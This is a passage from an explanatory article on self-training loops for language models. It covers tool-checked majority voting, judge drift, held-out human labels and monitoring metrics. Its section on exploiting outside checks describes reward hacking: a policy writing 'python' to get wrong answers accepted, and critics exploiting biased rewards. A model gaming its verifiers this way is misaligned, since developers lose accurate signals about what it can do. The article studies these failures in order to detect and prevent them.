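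A problem can pass such a check without being harder. One of the showcased problems starts from an exercise about a triangle with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$ and adds the condition $a/13 = b/15$. The condition already follows from the two given in the original exercise. By the law of tangents, it also gives the requested value directly,

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b} = \frac{13-15}{13+15} = -\frac{1}{14}.$$

The base model failed every attempt at this problem, so the reward for difficulty was high. But the added condition made the problem easier for anyone who noticed the shortcut.

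Formal proofs allow a stricter check. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses Lean 4, a programming language whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid. When the solver fails to prove a statement, the model writes a related, easier one for it to practise on. The compiler can confirm that a proof is right, but not that the statement was worth proving or that it expresses the intended question.

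### Running code before the vote

Outside checks can also improve majority voting on existing problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds code execution to TTRL, the test-time version of majority-vote training. A second language model reads each solution, writes a short Python program to check it, and compares the program's result with the solution's final answer. In the main experiment, solutions that pass get five votes each and the rest get one.

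Suppose that 25 solutions share a wrong answer and 16 have the right one. The check passes half of the right solutions and a fifth of the wrong ones, and each solution that passes counts as five votes instead of one. The right answer then gets 8 × 5 + 8 = 48 votes, and the wrong one gets 5 × 5 + 20 = 45. With these pass rates and vote weights, the check can overturn a wrong answer's lead only if the wrong answer has less than about 1.7 times as many solutions as the right one.

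Liao and colleagues tested how much the code contributed. The table gives results on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| Majority vote | 15.8% |
| Checks by a 1.5B coding model, no code run | 18.3% |
| Checks by a 1.5B coding model, code run | 20.8% |
| Checks by a 7B coding model, no code run | 20.0% |
| Checks by a 7B coding model, code run | 21.7% |
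| Checks by the policy itself, code run | 16.7% |

With the small checker, half of the five-point gain over voting came before any code ran. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so five points is one and a half problems. Still, checking beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers argue that the gain comes from checking rather than from the second model's knowledge. This fits two of the three models they tested, which could check their own work almost as well as the outside model could. For the model in the table, self-checking gave less than one point of the five-point gain.

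The interpreter is reliable, but a language model still has to write the right program. Across three policies, the small checker judged 73–75% of solutions correctly, but only 25–39% of the solutions it approved were correct. Combined with the share of correct solutions it approved, these figures imply that most solutions were wrong and that rejecting every solution would have been right about 80% of the time or more. The checker was still useful because an approved solution was about twice as likely to be correct as an average one. This also explains why giving approved solutions extra votes worked better than discarding every solution the checker rejected.

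With an even weaker 0.5-billion-parameter checker, the labels became less stable than under ordinary voting. Performance also depended on where the tool was used. When Liao and colleagues let the policy run code while solving and then took a vote on the results, it could perform worse than plain TTRL, perhaps because it made coding mistakes as well as reasoning mistakes.

Checking solutions doesn't have to increase the compute used in training. With 16 checked solutions per problem, the model reached 20.0% on AIME and used 60% fewer tokens than with voting over 64 unchecked ones. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, and checks by a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. These puzzles suit the method unusually well because a few logical formulas can express the whole problem.

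He et al. report preliminary evidence that self-verification can keep improving a model without the collapse they saw with voting and confidence-based rewards. Self-verification relies on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, so it probably won't carry over to questions of taste or advice.

### Judging answers without a right result

A developer can train the judge on tasks with known answers alongside open-ended ones that no program can check, such as deciding whether a letter of condolence is tactful. When the judge prefers a wrong proof or a program that fails its tests, the outside result can be used to correct it, and some of that skill may carry over to other judgments. The *Self-Taught Evaluators* experiment gives some support for this, since after training on reasoning questions, its judge improved most in categories other than reasoning.

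Training a model to judge answers using problems with known solutions can correct only the biases that make it misjudge those problems. If correct solutions in the training set tend to be longer, a preference for length will usually produce the right verdict and so go uncorrected. Solved mathematics problems also contain little information about whether people want a blunt reply or a gentle one.

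*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) updates a critic, a model that gives feedback on the policy's attempts, as the policy changes. This keeps the feedback relevant to the policy's current mistakes. But the critic and the policy are both trained on the signal from one external reward model, and the paper warns that if this signal is biased, the critic may learn to exploit it and the policy may learn the same error.

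Another approach is to test the reward before training begins. *Reward Engine* (2026), a method for agents that use tools on open-ended tasks, looks for counterexamples that the reward scores wrongly, then repairs the reward. Each repair must also pass all the earlier cases, as in software testing. The reward then stays fixed while in use, so the policy can't influence it. It can still become outdated if the agent behaves in new ways that the counterexamples didn't cover.

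### Small sets of human labels

Developers can keep a loop in check by having people label a small set of examples that never enters training, then stopping when performance on that set begins to fall. About 170 labelled problems were enough for Shafayat and colleagues to find a good stopping point. But a sample of that size is imprecise. If true accuracy is 30%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so when a developer picks the best of many checkpoints, part of its score may be luck. Reporting the final result fairly requires a separate set of labels.

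Stopping the loop can only yield the best model it has produced. If the judge has favoured the wrong answers since the first round, every checkpoint may be worse than the starting model.

For open-ended tasks, the held-out set would contain pairs of answers that people have compared. The number of pairs determines how small a change the developer can detect. In the hypothetical figures below, a judge agrees with people on about 75% of pairs. The figures for a developer who tests every judge on the same pairs, labeled only once, are based on 10% of verdicts switching between correct and incorrect from one round to the next.

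| Labelled pairs | Standard error of the change, new pairs each round | Standard error of the change, same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 400 | 3.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,600 | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |

A fall of twice the standard error is unlikely to be chance. With 400 pairs, that is about six points if the pairs are new and three if they are repeated. Repeated pairs give a more precise measurement, but their answers are too old to show how the judge handles the current policy's writing, so a developer needs some of each. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label, 400 new labels would cost at least $400 a round, far less than labelling a whole training set.

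A judge's average agreement with people can conceal a serious bias. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs and a judge always chooses the longer one. Its 70% agreement is close to the 72.4% that InstructGPT's reward models achieved, but it is wrong every time people prefer the shorter answer. Reporting agreement separately for pairs where people prefer the longer answer and pairs where they prefer the shorter one reveals the bias without extra labels.

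Labels used only for monitoring can show that a judge has drifted, but they can't correct it. To correct the drift, the developer has to collect human preferences on the latest policy's answers and train the judge or reward model on them. Repeating this between rounds also deals with the loss of accuracy on new batches that *CharacterFlywheel* measured. The new labels should include pairs on which the judge was confident, because a consistent bias produces confident mistakes that people may never see if they label only the uncertain pairs.

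### Exploiting the outside check

Outside checks are open to reward hacking too, as in the experiment where a policy learned to write "python" to get wrong answers accepted. Lai and colleagues cite *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff et al., 2026), which reports that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can lead to reward hacking.

Absolute Zero guards against one simple way of gaming a test. When the solver has to write a program from examples, it sees only half of them. A program that just listed the visible inputs and their outputs would fail on the rest. The hidden tests keep this shortcut from being rewarded, but they miss any behaviour they don't cover. A program could pass them all and still delete a file or run far too slowly.

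Checks that a language model writes may repeat the errors they are meant to catch. In the method of Liao and colleagues, a solution passes if a Python program written by the model returns the same final answer. If the model copies a mistaken equation from the solution into the program, the code will run without errors and the wrong solution will pass. This risk is probably greatest when the policy checks its own work, since it may misread the problem the same way both times.

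Outside checks are still useful despite these failures. A policy can't make a wrong derivative pass an exact check by writing a longer answer. Exact checks leave less room for exploitation, and developers can often reproduce any remaining exploit and add it to the tests. The remaining risk is mostly in what the check doesn't cover, so people need to read a sample of high-scoring outputs, especially those whose scores rose most.

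### What to measure in each round

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recommends separately evaluating the policy's ability, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of its training tasks. A single benchmark score can't show whether a policy has stopped learning or is learning from bad labels.

Five measurements cover most of the failures found in these experiments. A developer should take all five before the first round, as a baseline for later values.

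| Quantity | How to measure it | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Compare the judge with held-out labels, on old and new answers | Agreement falls while the policy's reward rises | Biases that the labelers share |
| Length | Average length on a fixed set of prompts | Steady growth, or a sudden drop | Longer answers that are really better |
| Variety | Number of distinct answers, and the chance that at least one of eight is right | Fewer correct answers across eight attempts | New answers that differ only in wording |
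| Concentration of votes | Share of solutions that match the winner, and how often the same answer wins on different problems | One answer wins on many unrelated problems | Different wrong answers on different problems |
| Distance from the starting model | KL divergence from the original model, on the current policy's responses | A sudden jump | Slow drift, and small changes with large effects |

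Votes normally become more concentrated as a model learns, so it is more informative to compare the winning answers across problems. A model may be improving if it becomes confident of 300 different answers, but it has almost certainly collapsed if it gives the same answer to 300 unrelated problems. In the DAPO experiment, counting the distinct winning answers would have revealed the collapse without an answer key.

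Developers should measure distance from the original model even if training resets the reference model each round. Useful training also changes a model, so a large distance isn't necessarily bad, but it becomes a stronger reason to stop if accuracy on held-out labels falls at the same time.

When a loop writes its own tasks, developers also need to know how many are sound. SymPy can check every integral, but for most subjects someone has to solve a random sample independently. If the true error rate is near 20%, a sample of 100 problems estimates it with a standard error of four percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a drop in label accuracy as large as the one Liu and colleagues report for R-Zero.
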